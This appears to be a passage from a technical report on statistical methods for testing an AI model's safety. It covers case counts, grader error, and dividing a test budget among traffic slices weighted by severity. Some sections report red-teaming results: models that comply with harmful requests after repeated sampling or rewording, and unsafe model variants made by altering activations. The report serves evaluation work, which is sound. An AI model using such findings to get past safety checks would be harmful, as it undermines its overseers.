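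If the test allows no failures, a good assistant that fails on only 0.1% of crisis messages will not pass about a quarter of the time, because it will fail at least one of the 299 cases. The company can allow a few failures if it runs more cases. For a 1% ceiling, it can allow one failure in 473 cases or two in 628, and the same assistant then passes the 628-case test 97% of the time. The company has to choose the number of cases and the allowed failures in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result is good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

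To detect a change between two versions, testers need enough failures from both to tell a real difference from chance. If the old version fails at rate p₁ and the new one at p₂, the usual approximation for the number of cases per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's *power*). For a rise from 2% to 5%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 cases per version. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automates this type of calculation.

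| What the company wants to do | Condition | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure if 5% of responses fail | 95% chance of seeing one | 59 |
| Find a failure if 2% of responses fail | 95% chance of seeing one | 149 |
| Show that the failure rate is below about 45% | No failures | 5 |
| Show that it is below 2% | No failures | 149 |
| Show that it is below 1% | No failures | 299 |
| Show that it is below 1% | At most two failures | 628 |
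| Show that it is below 0.1% | No failures | 2,995 |
| Detect a rise from 2% to 40% | 80% power | about 20 per version |
| Detect a rise from 2% to 5% | 80% power | about 585 per version |
| Detect a rise from 0.5% to 1% | 80% power | about 4,670 per version |

The formula is unreliable when there are very few cases, so the figure for a rise to 40% comes from an exact calculation. Twenty crisis cases would usually be enough to detect a rise that large, but five would not. Detecting small changes takes many more cases.

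Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, checked eight published test suites against numbers like these. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to support a 1% ceiling on the failure rate if every response is safe, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to support a 0.1% ceiling. When used to compare two models, none of the suites has even a 60% chance of detecting that the new model has halved a 1% failure rate.

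The company needs fewer cases to compare two versions if it gives both the same ones, because cases that both pass or both fail then add no noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives Miller's formula for this paired comparison. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 5% takes about 255 shared cases if the new version fails every case the old one failed, and about 430 if it fails only half of them.

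### What the floor depends on

None of these formulas includes the slice's traffic share. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

Traffic can indirectly affect the minimum number of test cases if the company bases its maximum failure rate on how many failures it will accept. To allow only one failure a day among 500 crisis messages, it would need a maximum rate of 0.2% and 1,497 test cases with no failures. A more common slice would need a lower maximum rate, and so more cases, to meet the same daily limit. For a given maximum rate, rarity makes cases more expensive to collect but doesn't reduce the number needed.

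Severity can justify both a lower ceiling on the failure rate and stronger evidence that the assistant meets it, and either one raises the minimum number of cases. Kaur works out the effect of demanding stronger evidence for someone who has to decide whether a model fails 1% of the time, which is too often, or 0.5%, which is acceptable, and who initially thinks the two are equally likely. If releasing the bad model would do ten times as much harm as delaying the good one, they should want 458 clean cases before release. If it would do 100 times as much harm, they should want 915, only twice as many.

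A clean result also supports a weaker prediction than people may expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, explain that when a program has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, if the assistant handles 300 crisis cases without a failure, the odds are about even that it will handle the next 300 crisis messages without one. At 500 crisis messages a day, it will receive those 300 in about 14 hours.

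Littlewood and Strigini still recommend such tests for critical systems, because they can rule out serious unreliability even when they can't demonstrate extreme reliability. They cite a software bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. It had more than a 1% chance of appearing on each mission, so a modest amount of realistic testing would very probably have exposed it.

It seems better for the company to start its count again with each new version than to count tests of earlier versions towards the floor, because retraining can change a language model's behaviour everywhere. Littlewood and Strigini note that evaluators of some safety-critical systems, such as nuclear ones, also start again and treat any changed program as a new one, because a change can introduce new faults. If the earlier tests were as good as 50 clean cases on the new version, counting them would reduce the number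 of new cases needed for a 1% ceiling to about 250.

The company also shouldn't treat an upper bound as an estimate. With five clean crisis cases, the bound of 45% would imply 225 crisis failures per million requests and an expected loss of 225,000, nearly five times the total for the whole invented assistant. The bound is that high because the company tested so few cases, not because the assistant behaved badly. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. They advise combining the test result with other knowledge about the likely rate. The company could use the bound to check the ceiling and a realistic estimate to calculate expected loss.

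### Cases that resemble each other

The numbers in the table assume independent cases. When several cases describe the same situation, testers can approximate their value with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases per situation and ρ measures how strongly results within a situation go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all pass or all fail). Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases they are worth. The table applies this to 300 clean crisis cases that describe 30 situations in ten versions each.

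| ρ | Independent cases they are worth | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a weak link of 0.1 nearly doubles the bound. Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the bound's formula is only a rough method, and recommends a model that represents the dependence directly.

A clean test has no failures that could cluster, so the company can't use it to estimate ρ. It would have to estimate ρ from an earlier version's failures or assume a cautious value. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the standard corrections for clustering understate the error when cases come from only a few sources, and that a test with one source per stratum can't measure the variation between sources at all. The paper therefore estimates this variation from data outside the test.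 If all the company's coded crisis messages came from one user, for example, the test couldn't show how the results might differ for someone else's code.

### Several attempts and long conversations

Because a model can answer the same message differently each time, testers often run each case more than once. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single attempt by Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 attempts on 92.5% of prompts, and three attempts matched it on 95%. According to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), three attempts or fewer can make a model look safer than it is.

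These results are about what one prompt can produce. If the company wants the average failure rate for a slice, one attempt at each of 300 different prompts gives an unbiased estimate. If ρ is 0.5, using the same 300 attempts on 60 prompts, five each, is worth only 100 independent cases. Extra attempts at all 300 prompts help, but with diminishing returns. Five attempts each, 1,500 in all, are worth 500 independent cases, and further attempts can't bring the total above 600. Repetition makes sense mainly when a new case costs much more than another run.

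The company also has to report what it counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. They did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would get one. The share of prompts that produce a harmful response can be much higher than the share of responses that are harmful. If each response has an independent 2% chance of failing, 9.6% of prompts will produce at least one failure in five attempts.

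Replies in a long conversation depend on one another, so 300 conversations of ten replies count as 300 cases, not 3,000. A ceiling on the failure rate for replies also doesn't apply to whole conversations, because if 0.2% of replies fail independently, about 2% of ten-reply conversations contain a failure. Prompts used to try to break the model can depend on one another too. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person or approach.

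### Mistakes by the grader

When another model grades the responses, its mistakes can easily outnumber the real failures. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relationship

measured rate = F + (T − F) × true rate,

where F is the share of good responses that the grader wrongly fails and T is the share of bad responses that it correctly fails.

Suppose the ceiling is 0.1% and the assistant's true failure rate is exactly that. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of good responses and catches 99% of bad ones, the measured rate is

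0.01 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%,

which is 11 times the true rate. In 3,000 cases, there would be about three real failures and 30 false ones.

A grader that misses 1% of real failures will measure a 0.1% failure rate as 0.099%, which hardly matters. But people sometimes use "a 1% false-pass rate" to mean that 1% of the responses that passed were actually failures. In that case the true failure rate is at least about 1%, ten times the 0.1% ceiling, even if the grader reports no failures.

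In principle, testers can correct for the grader's mistakes by rearranging the equation:

true rate = (measured rate − F) / (T − F).

Rogan and Gladen introduced this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models, using a set of human-graded responses to estimate F and T. The correction is useful when failures are common. Feng and colleagues illustrate their own method with a ceiling of 25%.

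When the ceiling is 0.1%, the uncertainty about F can be much larger than the ceiling itself. If people check 500 good responses and find that the grader wrongly failed five, F could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. By Feng and colleagues' formula, if F is 1%, people would have to grade about 28,000 good responses before even a perfect assistant had a 50% chance of passing.

Having people read every response the grader fails takes far less work. There are only about 33 in the example, and reading them removes the false failures. The false passes remain, but the company can allow for them by testing more cases. If the grader catches a share T of real failures and people confirm none of the failures it flags, the upper bound becomes 3/(nT). With a grader that catches 80% of real failures, the company needs 375 cases instead of 300 to reach the same bound.

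To estimate T, the company can give the grader known bad responses, including subtle ones. Reading a random sample of passes would not work, because the company would have to read all of them, about 3,000, to show that fewer than 0.1% are bad.

It should also repeat this check for each new version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that using one set of grader error rates for two models can bias the comparison if the grader makes different mistakes on each, especially when the grader is weak. For example, if a new version writes more warmly, the grader might miss more of its failures.

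### Testing many slices at once

If the company checks 20 slices to see whether any have got worse, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It therefore needs stricter tests, which require more cases. *evalci* adjusts for every comparison between models, including those by subset, so that people can't report only the striking ones. For three slices, a simple correction reduces the risk of a false alarm in each from 5% to 1.67%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% then takes about 780 cases instead of about 585.

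Ceilings need no such correction if every slice has to pass before release. If the true failure rate on crisis language is above its ceiling, the version has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice, however many other slices there are. Adding slices does make a good version more likely to be rejected. A version with a 90% chance of passing each of ten slices has only a 35% chance of passing them all. Running more cases and allowing a few failures reduces this problem.

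The correction applies if the company wants to state that all its upper bounds hold at once. To be 95% confident of a 1% upper bound in all three dangerous slices, it needs 408 clean cases in each instead of 299. If it only needs the upper bounds as release conditions, it can set a minimum of about 300 different situations per slice. That uses about 900 of its 10,000 cases, and it can divide the rest by other rules.

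### Failures too rare for any affordable floor

Even if the company spent its whole budget on crisis language, 10,000 cases without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such cases. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes far more, about ten million runs.

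*Importance sampling* can reduce these numbers by drawing cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then correcting for the difference. Suppose that 1% of crisis messages are in a private code, and that the assistant mishandles half of these but no others, so its true failure rate is 0.5%. A random sample of 300 crisis messages will contain about three in code. The company instead makes half of its 300 cases coded messages, and about 75 of them fail, or 25% of the total. Coded messages are now 50 times as common as in real use, so each failure counts for a fiftieth, and

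25% / 50 = 0.5%.

The typical error of this estimate is 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for the random sample. To get the same precision from random sampling, the company would need about 66 times as many cases. But to make this estimate, the company has to know that coded messages exist and what their true share of traffic is.

Kim and colleagues automated the search for inputs that models fail on. They wrote school maths problems as templates with about 100,000 variants each, and an algorithm learned which variants a model tended to get wrong and sampled those more often. For one model, 82% of the failures on one template involved the fraction 2/7. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. It is hard to apply to crisis messages because nobody can list all the variants and say how likely each one is.

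An early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), used very small language models, with one to four layers. It estimated how often random text of a given type would make them predict a particular next token (a word or part of one). Wu and Hilton used about four billion runs to establish the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both beat plain sampling. But the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and a single predicted token is much simpler than a harmful conversation.

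*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied importance sampling to full responses. Its starting point was that repetition reveals a lot. With one response to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 responses to each, it complied at least once with 74%. To avoid so many runs, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled k responses from that, and estimated the original model's rate as

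(1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x).

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the original and the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful response that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 responses were enough to measure rates of around one in 10,000.

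The method requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its model from another firm can't use it without that firm's help. It also depends on a grader, and the researchers tested it only on single messages and models without a separate reasoning step. Each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. When the researchers had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target, the chance of a harmful response sometimes rose by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the chance rose from about one in a million to 19%.

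Logit path extrapolation, a newer method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model, but blends its next-token scores with the original's in different proportions. Testers measure how often the model complies with a harmful request at blends where compliance is common, then extend the trend to the original model. In a test on Qwen 3 4B, the method was used to identify requests that the model had refused 100 times but would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. It matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and did better than importance sampling.

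That test measured how well the method sorts requests, not how accurate its estimated rates are, and it covered only one small model. The method also assumes the trend continues, which could be wrong if the two versions fail in different ways. For example, an unsafe version might readily describe suicide methods, while the original might fail only rarely, when it misreads a hint.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

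*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated across prompts instead. It estimated each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, even if the prompt had never done so, and took the ten highest. It then converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises, so the paper fitted a line and extended it.

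Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. Testing ten times as many prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the next two exponents are about 2.67 and 1.78, so the worst prompt in 10,000 has about a 0.2% chance and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Evaluators can therefore use a test of 1,000 prompts to estimate the risk from prompts far more dangerous than any in the test.

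Jones and colleagues tried this on older Claude models, using requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, and because the forecast uses only ten scores, it is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. The method also assumes that test and real prompts come from the same distribution.

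Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this happens whenever the test lacks a rare kind of input that real use contains, and they propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this training cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60.

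All of these methods depend on the inputs, or the distribution of inputs, that testers provide. They can show that a response which looked safe in 100 attempts will fail in 10,000, but they can't test a kind of message that nobody has collected. If the crisis slice has no coded messages, importance sampling can't draw them more often, and a line fitted to the other messages' scores can badly understate how dangerous coded messages are.

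## Dividing a fixed budget among slices

After giving each slice its minimum number of cases, the hypothetical company should divide the rest according to what it most wants to know. The split that best estimates the overall failure rate estimates expected loss very poorly, and finding as many failures as possible requires a third split.

In the formulas below, n is the total number of test cases, s is a slice's traffic share, p is its failure rate and w is its severity weight. As in the expected-loss example, the failure rates are 1% for everyday requests, 3% for account recovery and 2% for the other three slices.

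### Rules that ignore failure rates

Proportional allocation gives each slice

n × s

cases, which is how crisis language ends up with five.

Equal allocation gives each of k slices

n / k

cases, or 2,000 each here. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, use a version of this rule when they have language models write test questions. They define groups by attributes such as topic and difficulty, and guarantee each group at least an equal share of the questions so that common cases don't swamp the edge cases. The trouble is that the result depends on how finely the company slices its traffic. If it splits everyday requests into 16 topics, it has 20 slices, and crisis language drops from 2,000 cases to 500 although nothing about crisis messages has changed.

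The company can also give every slice a floor of f cases and divide the remainder by traffic:

f + (n − k × f) × s.

A floor of 300 cases in each of the five slices leaves 8,500 cases to divide. Crisis language gets 300 plus 4.25, and account recovery gets 300 plus 8.5. To reach whole numbers, the company can round every slice down and give any leftover cases to the slices with the largest fractional parts. Here, the one leftover case goes to account recovery.

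Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Say One Thing, Do Another?* to choose which actions of phone-operating agents people would check. Long presses made up 25 of the 4,516 actions in one of their datasets, so a proportional sample of 200 would have contained about one, but theirs contained six.

The floor rule is easy to explain and check. But it divides the cases above the floor by traffic, so billing gets 555 cases and crisis language gets 304.

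### Neyman allocation

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of cases among slices to estimate an average as precisely as possible. The rule gives more cases to slices whose results vary more, so it might help rare slices if their results vary a lot.

The estimated overall failure rate is the sum of each slice's measured failure rate times its traffic share. If a slice has m cases, the variance of this estimate (the square of its standard error) is

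Σ s² × p(1 − p) / m.

Adding a case to a slice lowers that slice's term by roughly s² × p(1 − p) / m². As long as an extra case helps more in one slice than in another, the company can improve the estimate by moving a case there. The best split is therefore the one in which an extra case would help equally everywhere, which means that m is proportional to

s × √(p(1 − p)).

The square root is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that assigning cases one at a time, each to the slice where it reduces the variance most, gives the best possible whole-number split.

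For the invented assistant, the standard deviation is 0.10 for everyday requests, 0.17 for account recovery and 0.14 for the rest. The standard deviations differ by less than a factor of two, while the traffic shares differ by a factor of up to 1,920. The allocation therefore depends almost entirely on traffic share, and crisis language gets 7 of the 10,000 cases. Even if the assistant failed on half of all crisis messages, the slice would get only about 25 cases.

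Neyman allocation hardly improves the overall estimate either, with a standard error of 0.1011 percentage points compared with 0.1015 for proportional allocation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small gain with real answers. The researchers grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, then repeatedly estimated its accuracy from 200 graded answers. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation, even though the Neyman rule used the true standard deviations, which a real tester would not know.

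A precise average may also be the wrong goal for a release decision. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers tests that gather evidence step by step on whether to adopt a new version. It points out that Neyman allocation can neglect the prompts that most limit how fast evidence builds up.

### Putting severity into the formula

Suppose the company wants a precise estimate of expected loss instead. An error in a slice's measured failure rate now matters in proportion to s × w, so the variance is

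Σ s² × w² × p(1 − p) / m,

and the same argument makes m proportional to

s × w × √(p(1 − p)).

For crisis language this is 0.0005 × 1,000 × 0.14 = 0.07. The products for the five slices add up to about 0.348, so crisis language gets 20.1% of the budget, or 2,010 cases. The table compares all five rules. Its last two rows give the standard errors of the overall failure rate, in percentage points, and of the expected loss per million requests (47,400).

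| | Proportional | Equal | Floor of 300, rest by traffic | Neyman | Severity-weighted Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 9,600 | 2,000 | 8,460 | 9,443 | 2,742 |
| Billing | 300 | 2,000 | 555 | 415 | 362 |
| Medication questions | 85 | 2,000 | 372 | 118 | 3,417 |
| Account recovery | 10 | 2,000 | 309 | 17 | 1,469 |
| Crisis language | 5 | 2,000 | 304 | 7 | 2,010 |
| Error in overall failure rate | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
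| Error in expected loss | 37,500 | 3,930 | 8,000 | 31,200 | 3,480 |

Proportional allocation can't reliably measure expected loss because the estimate depends so heavily on five crisis cases. The true loss from crisis language is 10,000, but the estimate is zero if all five cases pass and 100,000 if one fails. A proportional test would need about 1.16 million cases to match the precision of the severity-weighted split.

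Medication questions get the most cases under the severity-weighted rule, although crisis failures are ten times as severe. Medication questions are 17 times as common as crisis messages, so an error in their measured failure rate distorts the total more.

Equal allocation would need only about 28% more cases to match the best split. This is partly luck, because the rarest slices in the example happen to have the highest weights, so rarity and weight roughly cancel. Still, a company that can't agree on weights could reasonably divide its cases equally among a few sensibly chosen slices.

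The formula also assumes that every case costs the same. If a case in a slice costs c, the best number of cases is proportional to

s × w × √(p(1 − p)) / √c.

The rule uses a square root because extra cases bring diminishing returns. Morikawa and colleagues give the same correction for the ordinary Neyman rule. Suppose the company can afford 10,000 ordinary cases, but each crisis case costs nine times as much because clinicians must grade it. Crisis language then gets 478 cases instead of 2,010, but its share of the budget rises from 20% to 43%. If the company reported only the number of cases, it would seem to have cut its crisis testing.

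If severity varies a lot within a slice, the company should replace w × √(p(1 − p)) with the standard deviation of the harm per request, because harm is harder to measure when it comes from a few extremely bad failures than when the same total comes from many moderately bad ones. In the earlier example, where one crisis failure in ten had a severity of 9,100 and the others 100, the standard deviation rises from 140 to about 407, and crisis language would get about 4,220 cases.

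### Wrong weights and wrong guesses

With a crisis weight of 100 instead of 1,000, crisis language would still get about 245 cases, 49 times its share based on traffic. With a weight of 10,000, it would get about 7,150.

Using a somewhat wrong weight reduces precision less than these counts suggest. Suppose the right crisis weight is 1,000, but the company divides its cases using a weight of 100 or 10,000. In either case, the standard error of expected loss rises from 3,480 to about 5,280, an increase of about 50%. Proportional allocation makes the standard error almost 11 times as large as it is with the right weight.

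A floor on slice size limits the damage further. At a weight of 100, the crisis slice gets 245 cases, which is below the floor of 300, so the company would raise it to 300 and take 55 cases from the other slices.

Mistakes about failure rates usually have smaller effects, because the formula takes a square root. If the company guesses a crisis failure rate of 0.1% instead of 2%, which is 20 times lower, the slice gets about 540 cases, roughly a quarter as many. But if it guesses zero, the slice gets no cases. A company that based its guess on five crisis cases with no failures would stop testing crisis messages, even though five cases are too few to show that the failure rate is zero.

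The formula also assigns fewer cases to any slice where the last version did well, but a new version may fail more often there. The company should therefore keep its floors whatever the formula gives, and use a cautious guess for each slice's failure rate, such as the highest rate among recent versions.

A company can also ignore failure rates and divide the cases in proportion to s × w, the rule that Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos derived for tests in which every case passes. That gives 3,556 everyday cases, 333 billing cases, 3,148 medication cases, 1,111 account-recovery cases and 1,852 crisis cases. This split is close enough to the severity-weighted one that a company with poor failure-rate data loses little by using it.

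### What everyday requests lose

The extra cases for dangerous slices come almost entirely from everyday requests, which drop from 9,600 cases to 2,742. This raises the standard error of the failure rate on everyday requests from 0.10 to 0.19 percentage points.

Testing fewer everyday cases makes it harder to detect a rise in everyday failures. If the old version fails on 1% of everyday requests, a company with 9,600 everyday cases per version has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 1.4%. With 2,742 cases, it has the same chance only if the rate rises to about 1.9%, so it would often miss a rise to 1.5%. That rise would add 4,800 everyday failures per million requests. If each failure has a weight of 1, the added loss is nearly half of the current loss from crisis language.

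The severity-weighted rule assigns fewer test cases to everyday traffic because, under its weights, those cases reduce more uncertainty elsewhere. If clumsy summaries would drive customers away, the company may reasonably disagree with those weights, and it can either raise the weight on everyday failures or set a floor for everyday cases too. A floor of 5,000 everyday cases, with the rest divided by the severity-weighted rule, would still leave about 1,380 for crisis language.

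### Older rules for critical operations

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Williams's slides for Musa's course show how to divide 500 test cases for a call-forwarding telephone service. Recovering from a hardware failure has a probability of 0.000001 and adding a subscriber has a probability of 0.0005, so proportional allocation gives them 0.0005 and 0.25 cases, which both round to zero.

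Musa's method then makes two corrections. Every operation gets at least one test case, and critical operations, whose failure could cost lives or a lot of money, get an *acceleration factor*:

failure objective for the whole system / failure objective for the operation.

The objective for the whole telephone service is 100 failures per million calls, and the objective for hardware recovery is 0.025, so the factor is 4,000. Hardware recovery therefore gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 test cases. If the corrections push the total above the budget, the team scales all the numbers down but keeps at least one case per operation.

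The acceleration factor works like a severity weight, with the advantage that engineers can derive it from reliability targets they have already set. But two cases are still very few. They would expose a fault that breaks every recovery, but 81% of the time they would miss one that breaks a tenth of recoveries. The invented company would need a factor of 60 to raise crisis language from 5 cases to 300 this way. Multiplying a tiny number by a large one doesn't guarantee enough cases to support a particular claim, so the company still needs a floor on the number of cases.

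Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, came closer to the severity-weighted rule. He measured a program's unreliability by the expected cost of its failures in use. To estimate that cost, he used importance sampling and worked out which distribution of test inputs gives an unbiased estimate with the smallest variance. The severity-weighted rule has the same goal but applies to whole slices instead of individual inputs. AI companies would therefore not have to defend the idea from scratch, although both the rule and Gutjahr's result depend on how accurately testers estimate the costs of failures.

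### Learning the failure rates from a pilot

A company without earlier results can use *two-stage allocation*:

1. Test the same small number of cases in every slice.
2. Estimate each slice's failure rate from this pilot.
3. Divide the remaining cases with the severity-weighted formula, keeping the floors.

Small pilots can easily miss rare failures. If the assistant fails on 2% of crisis messages, a pilot of ten crisis cases has an 82% chance of finding no failures, and the slice then gets no more cases under the formula. Choi and colleagues, who also use pilots of ten per group, avoid this by adding half a failure and half a pass to each group. Ten passes then count as a failure rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. One failure in ten counts as 13.6%, which raises the slice's standard deviation by 65%, so a single chance failure can still shift many cases to that slice.

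Economists have studied this problem in experiments that compare a treatment with a control, where researchers use the same formula to set the size of each group. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that setting group sizes from a small pilot's estimates can give a less precise result than an even split, however large the main experiment is. This can happen when results vary about equally in both groups or when rare extreme values dominate. Safety tests can easily meet both conditions, since slices often have similar failure rates and most cases pass.

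Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated the problem with data from four field experiments. With a pilot of 30 people, the average loss of precision was infinite in six of nine designs. This happened because everyone in one pilot group sometimes had the same result, and the formula then assigned nobody to that group. He proposes moving away from the cautious split only as far as the pilot justifies. For two groups, he calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and puts the midpoint into Neyman's formula.

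The invented company could use this idea. Suppose it tests 90 crisis cases and all of them pass. That rules out failure rates above about 3.3%, so the standard deviation lies between 0 and 0.178. The company could take the midpoint, 0.089, which corresponds to a failure rate of 0.8%. If the other slices' figures stayed the same, crisis language would then get about 1,300 of the remaining 9,550 cases, while the simple method would give it none.

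Yamin also suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) cases in total, where n is the budget. For a budget of 10,000 cases, the pilot would be about 460, or about 90 for each of five slices. He derived the formula for two groups, so it is only a rough guide for five.

According to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), Sukhatme and Tang proposed a more cautious version of the method in 1975, which uses the pilot only to choose between proportional allocation and an estimated Neyman allocation. Morikawa and colleagues have a more ambitious version that updates the split after every case. Their algorithm draws a plausible variance for each slice from the results so far, then adds a case to the slice where it would help most if those variances were correct. The draws for a slice with few results vary widely, and some are high, so the algorithm keeps returning to that slice.

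In a replay of labelled online comments, this method's squared error was within about 8% of the best possible and 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation. Simple two-stage allocation could be more than ten times worse than the best possible when the pilots were small.

Testers may be able to skip the pilot. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses how much a stand-in model's answers differ in meaning to predict how much the results will vary. The method's squared error was about 16% lower than with simple random sampling, nearly as good as if the true variances had been known. But a stand-in model that gives the same harmful answer every time would make a dangerous slice appear to need few cases.

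Whatever method the company uses, it shouldn't simply pool the pilot cases with the later ones. The pilot's results decide how many more cases each slice gets, so a plain average can be biased, as Choi and colleagues explain. They use the pilot results only for the pilot cases themselves, and the later cases to represent the rest of the slice. In a slice with many thousands of possible messages, the later cases then determine almost the whole estimate. For a failure ceiling, the company can fix the number of later cases when the pilot ends and count only those.

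### Good estimates and many failures

All of these formulas are designed to give precise estimates. If the company wanted only to find severe failures, it could compare slices by failure rate times severity weight, which is the average severity-weighted failure count per test case. This is 20 for crisis language, 9 for account recovery, 2 for medication questions, 0.06 for billing and 0.01 for everyday requests. By this measure, the company should use all 10,000 cases on crisis language, at least until new cases reveal only faults it already knows about.

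*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) measures how far the two aims conflict. Earlier studies had mostly compared ways of choosing test cases for image classifiers. This one compares them on 17 language models that classify computer code, using three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, finding code that its developers have admitted needs improvement (technical debt), and finding security flaws.

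The study compared 13 strategies, 12 of which use a signal of how likely the model is to be wrong, such as low confidence. It covered seven signals and repeated each test 30 times. The table shows results for five strategies with 200 test cases, using the model's confidence as the signal wherever a strategy needs one. Each cell gives the typical error in estimated accuracy (in percentage points) and the number of failures found.

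| Strategy | Matching code | Technical debt | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5, 41 failures | 3.4, 80 failures | 3.4, 77 failures |
| Neyman allocation | 4.7, 51 failures | 4.4, 92 failures | 4.1, 79 failures |
| KCenterHT | 1.9, 42 failures | 2.8, 80 failures | 3.1, 76 failures |
| DeepEST | 5.6, 76 failures | 8.2, 102 failures | 8.5, 95 failures |
| RHC-S | 9.1, 83 failures | 11.7, 102 failures | 12.5, 92 failures |

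KCenterHT spreads its groups across the whole range of the signal, from safe-looking cases to risky ones, then samples at random within each group. Together with D²Strat, a similar method, it gave the best estimates overall, but it found about as many failures as random sampling. DeepEST and RHC-S found the most failures overall. RHC-S is more likely to pick a case the riskier it looks, while DeepEST looks for cases similar to those it has already picked and adds some at random. Their accuracy estimates were much worse than those from random sampling, even after correcting for how they chose cases.

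Neyman allocation estimated accuracy worse than random sampling when the groups were based on confidence. It did better on all three tasks when they were based on how unusual the model's internal representation of an input was. The formula therefore needs groups that differ in their failure rates, and testers can't assume that a convenient signal will produce them.

These results are a limited guide to safety testing. The models' accuracy ranged from 42% to 99%, so most of them failed far more often than the invented assistant does. Asgari and colleagues also counted all failures equally and left out models that write text or code. But the two aims also conflicted in the earlier work on images, and that conflict is a reason to keep a separate challenge set.

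Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, added severity to the criteria for choosing which scenarios to test. They used 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service scenarios, 24 of which never produced a failure. Each scenario had an impact score from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an irreversible action. Their method first estimates a scenario's failure rate from its features, such as whether it involves a payment, and updates the estimate after each run. It favours scenarios where the impact score multiplied by the estimated failure rate is high.

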